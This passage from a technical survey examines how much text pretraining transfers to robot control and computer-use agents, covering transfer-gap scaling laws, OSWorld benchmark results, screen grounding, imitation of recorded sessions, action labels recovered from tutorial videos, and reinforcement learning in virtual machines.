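The 2021 formula has no term for the amount of pretraining. It therefore can't separate a model that needs more text from one that has already got everything text can give it. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, varied that amount, using a form that Mikami and colleagues had proposed for images:

$$L(p, f) = \left(A\,p^{-\alpha} + G\right) f^{-\beta} + E$$

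$L$ is the loss on the new kind of data, $p$ the number of pretraining steps and $f$ the amount of fine-tuning data. $E$ is a floor that no model can get below, because the data is partly unpredictable. $A$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and the two exponents have nothing to do with those in the earlier formula. $G$ is the transfer gap. As pretraining becomes unlimited, $A\,p^{-\alpha}$ shrinks to nothing and leaves

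$$L(\infty, f) = G f^{-\beta} + E$$

If $G$ were zero, enough pretraining would bring the model's loss to the floor, and fine-tuning data could not reduce it further. The larger $G$ is, the more loss remains that only data from the new domain can reduce. "Unlimited" here means unlimited amounts of the same pretraining mix, so a different mix could have a different gap to the same target.

Barnett took 15 checkpoints from the training of Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights trained on a large text collection called the Pile. Barnett then trained each checkpoint on five kinds of data, in amounts from 10 to 1,100 tokens, for a total of 750 runs. The last column of the table gives the share of the loss above the floor that further pretraining could still remove at the final checkpoint, after 143,000 steps. It is calculated by putting the fitted values into the formula.

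| From the Pile to | Transfer gap $G$ | Floor $E$ | Removable by more pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies from an invented world | 2.57 | 0.54 | 2% |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 1.37 | 7% |
| Enron company emails | 0.60 | 1.37 | 18% |
| House cat genome | 0.55 | 2.68 | 2% |
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.17 | 1.76 | 20% |

For the invented biographies, pretraining had already lowered the loss nearly as far as it could, and the rest of the improvement had to come from fine-tuning on more biographies. With the fitted $\beta$ of 0.123, halving the remaining loss takes about 280 times as much fine-tuning data. For the mathematics papers, the confidence interval for the gap includes zero, so more pretraining might remove all of the excess loss.

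The cat genome has a slightly smaller gap than the Enron emails, which is odd because the emails were part of the Pile. Barnett's explanation is that the genome, with its high floor, has little structure for a model to learn. Random digits would also show a tiny gap, because there is almost nothing to transfer. A small gap is therefore a good sign only when the data contains something worth learning. This is a concern for recordings of people using computers, where much of the mouse movement is noise.

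Barnett suggests that the gap between cheap internet text and robot data may largely determine how hard it is to build general-purpose robots, but the study did not measure that gap. It also used only one model size, and its largest fine-tuning set was about two printed pages long.

### What the formulas leave out

Both formulas predict loss averaged over every token, but an agent's success may depend on only a few tokens. A coding agent with a low average loss can still fail by getting the path wrong in one delete command. The earlier argument about compounding errors is another reason that a small improvement in prediction may greatly improve an agent's success over 200 steps or barely change it.

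It is also uncertain whether the constants are informative outside text and code. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) applied the 2021 measure to heart recordings and found that pretraining saved data on all six tasks tested, though the effect was weak for a task far from the pretraining data. This agrees with the original result, but pretraining tended to save relatively more data for smaller models, whereas for Python the saving grew with model size.

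Hernandez and colleagues say that they tested neither supervised tasks nor reinforcement learning. The measure is harder to extend to reinforcement learning than to supervised tasks, because pretraining changes both what data the agent collects and how fast it learns from that data. An agent with no prior practice may also never score above zero, as in the household experiment, which leaves no finite amount of data to compare.

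Average reward also tends to rise in jumps. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) instead rates agents with Elo scores, as in chess, and finds that they rise steadily with the logarithm of training compute, though this result doesn't measure transfer. The paper also discusses an earlier measure, intrinsic performance, which expresses an agent's skill as the least training compute needed to match it. This measure is similar to effective data and could in principle be used to compare agents with and without pretraining.

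### Scaling laws fitted to robot data

Researchers have now fitted many such curves to actions. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* reports the same kind of power law for imitating recorded behaviour as for predicting text, with constants that depend heavily on the task, the architecture and the way the data is divided into tokens. For robots, Generalist AI gives the error in predicting the next action, after fine-tuning on a fixed amount of task data, as

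$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha_D}$$

where $D$ is the number of recorded movements in pretraining and $D_c$ and $\alpha_D$ are constants for the task. The company raises exactly the right question, how much task data a developer can "buy" with more pretraining. But this formula holds the task data fixed, so it contains no exchange rate between the two.

The same is true of work that pretrains on videos of people using their hands. *EgoScale* (2026) found that prediction loss falls in an almost perfect straight line against the logarithm of video hours, though it tested only five amounts, from 1,000 to 20,000 hours. Robot performance improved as the loss fell. *UniWAM* (2026) found a similar line in experiments with 250 to 5,000 hours of robot recordings. *EgoStudy* (2026) comes closer to measuring how much robot data the video replaces because it includes models that were not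 pretrained on human video. But that measurement requires varying the amounts of both video and robot data, and *EgoStudy* too keeps the robot data constant.

The nearest robot equivalent of the 2021 measurement is in a paper from the Toyota Research Institute. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) compared policies trained from scratch on single tasks with a policy pretrained on about 1,700 hours of robot demonstrations and then fine-tuned. The pretrained policy matched the others with less than 30% of the task data, and with 15% on one real task, which is a multiplier of between three and seven. The comparison used task performance instead of loss, and the pretraining data consisted of robot actions rather than text.

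Chand and Villa Floran (2026), in *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?*, define a "data-efficiency multiplier". If one model reaches a given success rate with $B$ demonstrations and another needs $B'$ to do at least as well, the multiplier is $B/B'$. By this measure, $\pi_{0.5}$, a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, needs two to five times fewer demonstrations than its predecessor $\pi_0$ on simulated tasks. The two models share an architecture and an underlying vision-language model, and differ mainly in the robot and web data used to train them afterwards. Because both start from the same text pretraining, the multiplier does not measure its benefit.

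The saving also seems to shrink as the number of demonstrations grows, as it did for Python. On two of the four sets of tasks, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$ perform almost equally well when trained on all the available data. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) used more demonstrations, 10,000 of chess moves, and found that a model without robot pretraining learned just as fast as $\pi_{0.5}$, though it tested only that amount.

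Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, found that a small policy trained from scratch overtook $\pi_{0.5}$ on a real robot arm at 100 demonstrations and stayed ahead with more. This could be ossification, or $\pi_{0.5}$ may have trained too little on the larger sets, since the number of training steps stayed the same as the data grew.

### Scaling laws fitted to computer use

For agents on computers, the most thorough law comes from Apple. Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, generated 458,752 tasks in simulated apps, had a strong model solve them, and trained 849 smaller models on different selections of the solutions. The agents act by writing code that calls the apps' functions. The fitted law predicts success on apps outside the training data:

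$$\hat{P} = \sigma\big(c_0 + c_A \log_2(A\,S\,D)\big)\;\sigma\big(b_0 + b_T \log_2 T\big)^{\nu}$$

$A$ is the number of apps, $T$ the number of tasks per app, $S$ the number of different databases per task, and $D$ the amount of irrelevant data mixed in. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the remaining symbols are fitted constants. The first factor sets a ceiling, and the second determines how close the agent gets to it. On the largest runs, which were left out of the fit, the average error was 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.17 for a law that used only the total number of tasks.

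That difference complicates any multiplier expressed in demonstrations. With 64 to 512 tasks, models did best when the tasks came from only 8 apps. With 4,096 or more, 64 apps were clearly better. The amount of training a thousand demonstrations provide therefore depends on how they are spread across apps, whereas a million characters of Python is a roughly fixed quantity. *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (Li, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) had already reported the same difficulty on Android phones, where robust performance on complex tasks took one or two orders of magnitude more demonstrations if the agent hadn't trained on that kind of app or task.

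Apple's law also excludes the contribution of pretraining by design, because it sets zero at whatever the pretrained model could already do, which was often a lot. On the harder version of AppWorld, a test with simulated everyday apps, the model with 27 billion weights completed 61.5% of tasks without any of this training. The model with 9 billion weights started at 26.4% and reached 56.2% after training on 32,768 well-chosen tasks. The larger model's head start was bigger than the smaller model's gain from all that training, but it may have come from agent data in the larger model's original training as well as from text.

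Work on screen-based tasks has concentrated on records of how an interface changes after a click, which are easier to collect than other action data. *UI-Oceanus* (2026) found that scores rise roughly with the logarithm of the amount of such data, from 47.9% to 52.7% for a model with 2 billion weights and from 61.5% to 65.0% for one with 32 billion. In *Scaling GUI Agents with Visual State Transitions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one model on demonstrations, with and without first training it on this kind of data. With the earlier training, the model averaged 67.2% on a desktop test after 2,000 demonstrations, about the same as the 67.1% it reached after 18,000 without it, which is a saving of roughly nine times.

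The ninefold saving was in labelling, because the click records came from those same 18,000 demonstrations with the instructions removed. The ratio is also very sensitive to small errors in the score. Nine times more data had raised the unprepared model's score by only 2.2 points, and on a curve that flat, a one-point error changes the ratio enormously. Hernandez and colleagues ran into the same problem with Python once data became plentiful.

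The 2021 study measured how much Python data pretraining on text replaces, but none of these studies measures the same for action data. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that controlled scaling studies in robot learning are still rare. Computer use is also difficult to study this way because a screen agent that started from random weights would have to learn English from its demonstrations before it could follow an instruction. The resulting $D_T$ would be huge and would mostly reflect the data needed to learn to read.

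Barnett's design avoids this problem because it compares successive checkpoints of one text-trained model and doesn't need a model trained from scratch. Applying it to logs of actions would give a transfer gap from text to computer use, though only in terms of loss. This would probably take little compute, since all 750 of Barnett's runs together used less than a millionth of the compute used to train Llama 3 70B, a large open model of the time.

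## Web pages and desktop screens before any action training

No one has measured the transfer gap from text to computer use, but zero-shot success on websites and desktops is easy to observe. The overall success rate only partly shows how much transfers, because each step requires several skills and a failure in any one can spoil the step.

If a user asks for a darker photo in GIMP, a free image editor, the model has to interpret the request and identify the menu that contains the brightness control, which is Colors. It then has to find the word "Colors" on the screen, output a click at that position, and check in the next screenshot whether the menu opened. Many web pages explain where the control is, but few describe what the screen looks like after a missed click.

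### Four ways to present an interface

How much of this work falls to the model depends on what the harness feeds it. The survey from ICLR Blogposts lists four main forms of input:

- Page source is the page's HTML. The model can pick a target by its number in the code.
- An accessibility tree is a text list of the elements on the screen, which operating systems and browsers provide for tools such as screen readers.
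- A screenshot is only an image, which leaves all the grounding to the model.
- Set-of-marks is a screenshot with a numbered box around each element. The model outputs a number instead of coordinates.

Page source and accessibility trees suit a model trained on text because it can find a control by reading. Reading code isn't trivial, though, because a label that appears beside a box on the screen may be far from it in the HTML. In *Understanding HTML with Large Language Models*, a simple rule that took the closest text as the label was right 57% of the time, while fine-tuned language models reached 84%.

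A desktop's raw accessibility tree, which describes the screen as text, can run to millions of tokens, and some programs don't provide a usable one. Screenshots work with any program a person can see.

### Web pages as text

Early web agents mostly read the page as text. *Understanding HTML with Large Language Models* tested models on MiniWoB, a set of small simulated web pages with tasks such as logging in with a given username. Among models fine-tuned on the same 12,000 demonstrations, text pretraining raised the success rate from 11.1% to 51.8% for T5, a Google model with three billion weights, and from 15.6% to 48.8% for the smaller LaMDA.

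These numbers help show whether the overall gain came from prose or markup. About 12.5% of LaMDA's pretraining corpus was code and T5's contained none, yet T5 gained at least as much, so prose alone can provide much of the benefit. The comparison is imperfect because T5 also reads its input in both directions, which the researchers think suits HTML.

The same study comes close to measuring effective data for one part of a step, recognising what a control is for. After fine-tuning on about 1,000 labelled page elements, such as e-mail boxes and submit buttons, the pretrained T5 classified such elements more accurately than the same network trained from scratch on the full set of more than 20,000.

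WebArena, a harder test from 2023, has 812 tasks on five working websites, including a shop and a forum. GPT-4 completed 14.4% of them with no action training. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AgentOccam*, suspected that much of the problem was the interface, and they changed it without training the model or showing it any examples. They removed the commands for hovering and key combinations, reasoning that language models hadn't learned to think about mouse position or keyboard use. They also replaced scrolling with a view of the whole page, because agents scrolled aimlessly when a link wasn't in view.

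Together with other changes, this raised success from about 16.5% to 43.1%, so the model evidently already had much of the required competence. But part of the gain came from better support for memory and planning, since the other changes included shorter page descriptions, a trimmed history and commands for making and dropping plans.

Later general models do better on harder web tasks. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a collection of tedious chores on WebArena's sites, reports 37.3% for Gemini 2.5 and 50.0% for GPT-5 on a set of 102 tasks. These scores can't count as zero-shot results, because the models' developers publish little about the training data, which may include much computer use.

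### OSWorld and its first scores

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended testing from web pages to the whole desktop. Each of its 369 tasks starts in a virtual machine, a simulated computer, with files and programs already open. The model controls the mouse and keyboard by writing short lines of Python, such as `click(300, 540)`, and in the first experiments it had at most 15 steps. A script then checks the resulting state of the machine, so any route to the right result counts. If the task was to delete Amazon's cookies, for example, the script reads the browser's cookie records.

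Thirty of the tasks are impossible, for instance because they ask for a feature that doesn't exist, and the agent earns credit for reporting this. An agent that declared every task impossible would score 8.1%.

Computer science students who hadn't used the software before completed 72.36% of the tasks. They succeeded on 85% of those that took people less than a minute, but only about 50% of those that took more than three. The first models did far worse:

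| Model | Accessibility tree | Screenshot | Both | Set-of-marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (GPT-4V with images) | 12.2% | 5.3% | 12.2% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o | 11.4% | 5.0% | 11.2% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.8% | 5.4% | 5.1% | 7.8% |

No model working from screenshots alone reached 8.1%, the score it would have earned by giving up immediately. The accessibility tree more than doubled the two OpenAI models' scores but didn't improve Gemini's, so a text interface isn't enough by itself.

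Success also depended on how much of the task a model could do in text. With the accessibility tree, GPT-4 completed 20.8% of operating-system tasks, many of which a terminal command can solve, and 3.6% of office tasks, which involve a lot of clicking in documents and spreadsheets. The students scored 75.0% and 71.8%. There were only 24 operating-system tasks, so GPT-4 completed just five, but individual cases fit the pattern. Agents easily recorded processor use for 30 seconds but struggled to erase the highlighting in a document. One agent that was told to cut a video with GIMP used a command-line tool instead.

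Xie and colleagues examined 550 failures and found misplaced clicks in more than 75% of them, often after the agent had written a sound, detailed plan. Missing knowledge also caused failures. An agent asked to reduce the brightness of an image in GIMP tried menus at random until it ran out of steps.

A later paper, *Watch and Learn* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025), reports that OpenAI's o3 completed 21.8% of tasks on its own, and 50.6% when it only described each action and a small model trained to locate elements on the screen supplied the coordinates. o3 could therefore plan at least half of the tasks well enough to complete them, although its training had included much more than text prediction.

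The revised test, OSWorld-Verified, replaced the original in July 2025, and a successor with longer tasks appeared in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified from screenshots in August 2026, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results. This is well above the students' score on the original tasks. The leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5 as a "general model", a label the *OSWorld* website uses for any model with broad abilities, whether or not its developers trained it on computer use. The high scores show that models can learn these tasks, but the weak early models are more useful as evidence of what models know before such training.

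### Which steps an untrained model gets right

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *VideoAgentTrek*, tested a model one action at a time before they trained it. The model was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model from Alibaba with seven billion weights. Their test, AgentNetBench, consists of 100 recorded tasks on Windows and macOS. At each step the model receives the recorded situation and proposes the next action, which counts as correct if it matches one of the acceptable options. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 38.5% of steps right overall, but the rate varied enormously by type of action:

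| Action | Steps right |
|---|---|
| Scroll | 61.5% |
| Type text | 60.5% |
| Click | 40.2% |
| Press a key | 28.6% |
| Press a key combination | 25.0% |
| Move the pointer | 18.9% |
| Declare the task finished | 18.8% |
| Drag, double-click or right-click | 0% |

Typing is closest to pretraining because the model produces text and can often copy the words from the instruction. Scrolling doesn't require a precise target. To click, the model has to choose the right control and locate it, and the success rate is 20 points lower.

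The model probably scored zero on right-clicks, double-clicks and drags because it almost never chose these actions, or wrote them in a form that the test didn't accept. Poor aim can't explain the zeros, because a right-click requires the same aim as a left click. A model that gets 40% of its clicks right should sometimes succeed at right-clicking if it tries. Dragging requires two correct positions, so it should work about 16% of the time if each position is right 40% of the time. This kind of gap may need little training to close, and fine-tuning on human demonstrations raised double-clicks from zero to 52.6%.

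The low score for declaring a task finished is more worrying, because this step doesn't require the model to aim at anything on the screen. The model has to compare the screen with the goal and recognise that the task is done. Manuals explain how to reach a result, but readers have to notice for themselves when they have reached it.

The profile suggests that text pretraining teaches a model much of what to type and some of what to click, but little about exactly where to click, how to use less common mouse actions or when to stop. It doesn't isolate the effect of text, since Qwen2.5-VL had also trained on images. Lu, Xu and colleagues describe the model as "not sufficiently pretrained on computer-use tasks", so it may have seen some of these tasks too.

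The model gets 38.5% of single steps right, which leads to very few completed tasks. If every step had to be right and the steps were independent, it would complete 5.7% of three-step tasks and 0.8% of five-step tasks. Song and colleagues measured a completion rate of 1.9% on OSWorld-Verified with up to 50 steps per task, while Lu, Xu and colleagues report 4.5% for the same model. The difference is about ten tasks and could easily come from the harness.

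Yutori lists the larger version of the same model, with 72 billion weights, at 5.0%, even with 100 steps per task. Making the model ten times larger therefore added only a few points, whereas training the small one on recorded actions brought it to 13% or more. These results are consistent with Qwen's original training data transferring poorly to desktop control.

### Do agents need more knowledge or more foresight?

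A model might struggle with a program because it doesn't know the program, in which case an explanation might help, or because it knows the program but doesn't foresee what its actions will do. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues tested both possibilities in November 2026 in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*.

The researchers paired each of 360 tasks from OSWorld and 169 from ScienceBoard, a test that uses specialised scientific software, with one tutorial. For 110 of the OSWorld tasks, they found a tutorial online and checked that a person could complete the task by following it. For the rest, they gave Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash the task's first screenshot and had it search the web and write a tutorial.

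The agents used three recent Qwen models. At each step, the model proposed three actions in words, such as "click the red button", and was then prompted to judge them and pick one. A separate model trained for grounding found the coordinates. This removes most of the difficulty of aiming, so the study mainly tests knowledge and judgement.

To test foresight, Nguyen and colleagues added a world model, which predicts the result of an action. One version described the next screen in words. Another gave perfect predictions because the harness carried out each proposed action in the virtual machine, saved the resulting screenshots, and reset the machine before the judge chose. The table gives success rates averaged over three runs, with up to 50 steps for OSWorld tasks.

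| Set-up | OSWorld, Qwen3-VL-8B | OSWorld, Qwen3-VL-32B | OSWorld, Qwen3.8-27B | ScienceBoard, Qwen3-VL-32B | ScienceBoard, Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tutorial | 32.5% | 47.4% | 65.1% | 18.3% | 30.4% |
| Tutorial | 46.8% | 57.4% | 71.0% | 40.2% | 48.3% |
| Tutorial and real screenshots three steps ahead | 47.5% | 58.0% | 72.3% | 42.4% | 49.9% |

Tutorials added 6 to 14 points on everyday software and 18 to 22 points on scientific software. Adding perfect foresight to the tutorials gained at most about 2 more points, and none of those differences was statistically significant. Predictions in words gave no consistent benefit and made the smallest model worse. Without a tutorial, foresight in the form of real screenshots from two steps ahead raised the 32-billion-weight model from 47.4% to 50.6%, a smaller gain than tutorials gave.

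Missing knowledge thus limits performance, especially on software that few people write about. On OSWorld it limits the strongest of the three models less, since that model gained 6 points and the weakest gained 14. The comparison may overstate the role of knowledge, because a tutorial written for a specific task also supplies a plan. But on the 110 tasks with online tutorials, the 32-billion-weight model scored 74.5% with the human tutorials, which describe a feature in general terms, and 75.0% with the generated ones.

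That model had completed 69.6% of these 110 tasks without help, compared with 47.4% of all 360. Its pretraining data may have included similar tutorials, or tasks with existing tutorials may be easier.

Even with a tutorial and a view of future screens, the best agent failed more than a quarter of OSWorld tasks and half of ScienceBoard tasks. Nguyen and colleagues had Gemini classify 2,116 OSWorld failures in which the judge had seen real future screenshots. The most common cause was misjudging whether the task was complete, often by stopping too early. The second most common was failing to recognise progress, such as repeating an action that had already failed. These errors match the untrained Qwen model's weakness at declaring a task finished. However, the evidence is limited to one family of models, and a judge trained to reason about future screens might make better use of them.

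### Is computer use hard because it is easy for people?

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests but lacked the perception and mobility of a one-year-old, a contrast now called Moravec's paradox. Yu Su argues in *Computer Use* (2025) that a modern version applies to language models, which excel at mathematics and code but struggle with computer screens that people use without effort. The usual explanation of the original paradox is that evolution refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, and that both work largely below conscious awareness, so people can't easily describe how they perceive and move.

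Su gives several reasons why the same might hold for computers. A screen shows only part of the program behind it, and the user has to infer the rest. Every website has its own names and procedures, so a piece of work is an "issue" on one and a "ticket" on another. Agents lack personal context that users take for granted, such as which brand of groceries the user buys. People also never write down much of their practical know-how, such as how a particular company handles reimbursements.

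The results for models without action training support part of this. Qwen2.5-VL was very bad at double-clicking and at noticing that a task was done, both of which people do without thinking. GPT-4 also did much better on operating-system tasks, where a written command can often replace the mouse, than on office tasks that require a lot of clicking.

Computer use isn't always easy for people. The students failed more than a quarter of OSWorld's tasks and about half of the long ones. People have also already written down some of the knowledge that agents lack. Tutorials helped most on specialised scientific software, and a model was able to write them from what it found on the web. Better retrieval or more text can reduce gaps of this kind.

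Su also warned that agents might fall short of real autonomy for years, much as computer vision took decades longer than its pioneers expected. When the essay appeared, agents scored roughly 30% to 60% on the usual tests. About a year later, they reached 86% on OSWorld-Verified. That progress makes the comparison with vision look too pessimistic for tasks of this kind, though the score is still below the 95% or so that Su thinks many uses require. OSWorld barely tests personal context or unwritten company procedures, because each task comes with its own instruction, files and checking script.

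## Training a model to operate a computer

As released, Qwen2.5-VL-72B completes 5.0% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCUA*, raised this to 45.0% with further training. Developers usually add such training in a rough order. They continue pretraining on material about computer use, teach the model to find things on a screen, have it imitate recorded sessions, and finally use reinforcement learning in virtual machines. Because recordings are scarce, some also recover sessions from tutorial videos.

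### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining is another name for the midtraining described earlier. Wang and colleagues used a mix that included screen elements paired with their positions, tutorial-style demonstrations, and captions describing how a screen changed after an action. The model with 72 billion weights trained on 250 billion tokens at this stage and 16 billion in the next, which concentrated on recorded tasks.

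Much of the training data was unrelated to operating a computer. For a smaller model, OpenCUA-7B, 60% of it was general material such as mathematics, long documents and questions about pictures. Wang and colleagues found that this material made the models better agents, probably because it kept them from losing knowledge and reasoning ability they already had.

It is hard to tell from these models how much continued pretraining contributes by itself. The tutorial-video experiment described below measures that contribution more directly.

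### Finding things on the screen

Grounding data pairs a description of a screen element with its position. For *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (Feizi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators carried out more than 10,000 tasks in 87 open-source desktop programs, then drew a box around every visible element in 56,000 screenshots. A screenshot had 64 boxes on average, and a typical box covered about 0.13% of the image. A language model turned the boxes into instructions, some naming an element and others describing its function or its neighbours. The researchers took 700,000 training examples from this dataset, called GroundCUA.

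Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL raised the average share of clicks that landed in the right box on four grounding tests from 52.3% to 68.4% for the 3-billion-parameter model, and from 56.6% to 71.8% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Gains were much larger on a fifth test, which draws on nearly the same programs as the training data. Accuracy improved most on icons. Pretraining on text helps less with icons because they have no words for the model to match against the instruction.

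Reinforcement learning on 10,000 more examples, with a higher reward for clicks nearer the middle of the box, added only 1 to 2 points to the average across the five tests.

To try the smaller model on whole tasks, Feizi and colleagues paired it with OpenAI's o3 as the planner, the arrangement described in the previous section. The success rates on OSWorld-Verified were:

| Type of task | o3 alone | o3 with the grounding model |
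|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Office | 14.5% | 47.0% |
| Everyday programs | 21.4% | 55.0% |
| Professional programs | 38.8% | 73.5% |
| Several programs at once | 16.5% | 36.5% |
| All | 23.0% | 50.6% |

The grounding model made no difference to operating-system tasks, where commands can often replace clicks, but more than tripled the score on office tasks. Jedi-7B, the grounding model in the earlier experiment, was trained on more than ten times as many examples and reached 51.0% with the same planner. Careful human labelling seems to have made up for the smaller training set.

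Accurately locating items on a screen, known as grounding, is of little use without a planner like o3. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scores 46.5% on a grounding test built from OSWorld's desktop, about the same as the 45.7% scored by a smaller model that Wang and colleagues trained on recorded tasks. On the OSWorld tasks themselves, Qwen2.5-VL-32B completes 3.9% and the smaller model completes 23.0%.

### Imitating recorded sessions

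Wang and colleagues built a recorder that runs in the background on annotators' own computers and saves screen video and every mouse and keyboard event. Their public dataset, AgentNet, contains 22,625 tasks with an average of 18.6 steps. About 12,000 come from Windows, and the rest are split between macOS and Ubuntu, a version of Linux. According to Song and colleagues, the dataset took six months to annotate and cost more than $32,000, or about $1.45 per task.

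A single task can produce thousands of low-level events. Software merges these into clicks, scrolls and typed strings, then pairs each action with the screen just before it. For a click, the screen must be from before the mouse started to move. Otherwise the pointer would already be on the correct button, and the model could learn to click wherever the pointer is.

Training on screenshots and actions alone, with about 27,000 recordings, produced a success rate of only 4.4% on OSWorld. Wang and colleagues then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write out reasoning for every step, covering what was on the screen, whether the last action had worked and what to do next. They left mistaken steps out of the training targets but kept the later reasoning for identifying and correcting those mistakes. Trained on a similar number of recordings with this reasoning added, Qwen2-VL-7B reached 18.5%.

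A recording shows what a person clicked but not why. Written reasons may have helped so much because they supply the missing part in words, the form that most of a language model's knowledge takes. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already operate a computer, so some of the gain came from its skill rather than the annotators'.

The full recipe raised Qwen2.5-VL-32B's score on OSWorld-Verified from 3.9% to 34.8%, and the 72-billion-parameter version's from 5.0% to 45.0%. Training the smaller model took about 40,000 recordings, some of which aren't public. The larger model's training used more recordings, plus 8,000 sessions that o3 and a grounding model generated.

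The two models were 1 point apart before this training and 10 points apart after it. The larger model's additional data explains some of the difference. Pretraining probably also gave the larger model more information about the tasks, which it couldn't use until it had learned to click reliably and recover from mistakes. If so, zero-shot scores understate what pretraining contributes.

Scores on single steps tell a similar story. Wang and colleagues ran AgentNetBench, the test of individual actions described in the previous section, on models that had trained on AgentNet and models that hadn't:

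| Model | Mouse actions | Typing and keys | Declaring the task finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.7% | 40.8% | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 66.6% | 47.2% | 41.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.2% | 52.6% | 50.5% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 79.0% | 62.0% | 44.3% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 81.9% | 66.1% | 55.7% |
| OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 71.7% | 57.3% | 80.0% |

The smallest Qwen model almost never stopped when it had finished a task, but the largest did so half the time without this training. The difficulty with stopping is therefore partly due to small model size. Aim improved little between the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models, while imitation raised it by 15 points for the 32-billion-parameter model and 28 for the smallest.

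OpenAI's system matched the human mouse actions less often than the OpenCUA models, which had trained on recordings like those in the test, but it was much better at recognising when a task was finished. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, which penalises an agent for stopping too early, whereas a model trained by imitation mostly sees sessions that ended when they should. This is a plausible explanation for the difference, but the systems differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

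### Recovering actions from tutorial videos

The web has a huge number of screen recordings in which someone demonstrates a program, but they come without a log of clicks and keystrokes. An inverse dynamics model fills in the log. An agent's policy has to choose the next action. An inverse dynamics model $g$ sees the screens before and after an action, $o_t$ and $o_{t+1}$, and only has to work out what the action was:

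$$\hat{a}_t = g(o_t, o_{t+1})$$

Inferring an action from the screenshots before and after it is much easier than choosing an action, because the model doesn't need to know what the person was trying to achieve. If a menu is closed in one screenshot and open in the next, somebody probably clicked on its name.

Song and colleagues trained such a model on 600,000 examples, each consisting of a screen, an action and the resulting screen. Software collected the examples by browsing live web pages, so the correct action was always known. The model predicts which of six basic actions took place, its position on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, and any text typed. It identified the action and all its details correctly in 91.7% of held-out examples, compared with 70.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model from Google.

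The researchers then applied it to 53,125 YouTube tutorials covering 69 programs. Fine-tuning on the recovered sessions raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 1.9% to 13.0% on OSWorld-Verified. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which its developers had already trained for computer use, rose from 27.3% to 31.1%.

Label quality mattered a great deal. Song and colleagues also labelled the same videos with UI-TARS itself, which got 72.3% of the held-out actions right. Training on those labels brought Qwen to only 5.4% and lowered UI-TARS to 23.8%. The labelling accuracy figures come from web pages like those in the inverse dynamics model's training data, so that model may be less accurate on videos of desktop programs.

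The recovered sessions were less useful when included in a model's prompt. Relevant sessions with the actions and reasoning written out raised o3's score from 21.8% to 24.3%, while screenshots alone did not improve it.

*VideoAgentTrek* (Lu et al.) uses two models to identify actions in video, because a continuous video doesn't show where one action ends and the next begins. One model marks the start and end of each action, and the other works out details such as where a click landed. Both learned from recordings made with the OpenCUA tool, whose logs contain the true actions. The first model found 70% of the actions in held-out recordings but only 8% of single key presses, which often leave little trace on the screen. Reviewers judged the second model correct on 66% of 500 actions from unseen tutorials.

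From 39,000 videos, this process produced 1.52 million steps, or 26 billion tokens. Lu and colleagues continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on them, then fine-tuned it on 8 billion tokens of human recordings:

| Training | Steps right on AgentNetBench | Tasks completed on OSWorld-Verified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 4.5% |
| Imitation of human recordings only | 64.1% | 9.3% |
| Half of the videos, then imitation | 68.1% | 13.3% |
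| All of the videos, then imitation | 69.3% | 15.8% |

Imitation accounts for most of the improvement in single steps. The videos added 5 points there but raised the number of completed tasks by 70%, as one would expect if a task usually fails because of one bad step among many. The videos also helped the model benefit from a higher step limit. When the limit went from 20 steps to 50, the model's score rose from 14.1% to 15.8% with the videos but stayed at 9.3% with imitation alone.

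The experiment doesn't show that the actions in the videos were responsible, because the model with video training processed about four times as many tokens as the one without. No comparison model was trained on 26 billion tokens of something else.

Surprisingly, these labels helped even though a third of them were probably wrong and labels of roughly that quality had harmed UI-TARS. The order of training may explain the difference. Lu and colleagues finished with clean human recordings, which could correct errors learned from the labels, while UI-TARS finished on the noisy labels. UI-TARS also had more skill to lose than Qwen, which started near zero and improved even with the poorer labels.

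### Practice in virtual machines

Agents trained by imitation succeed inconsistently. An OpenCUA model with 7 billion weights completed 18.4% of OSWorld tasks in a single attempt and 39.2% at least once in 16 attempts. Reinforcement learning can make these occasional successes more frequent.

In a common version, the model attempts the same task several times, say eight, each in its own virtual machine. A checking script like OSWorld's scores each attempt 1 or 0. Training then makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. If all eight fail, none is above or below average and the model learns nothing, so training usually starts with imitation.

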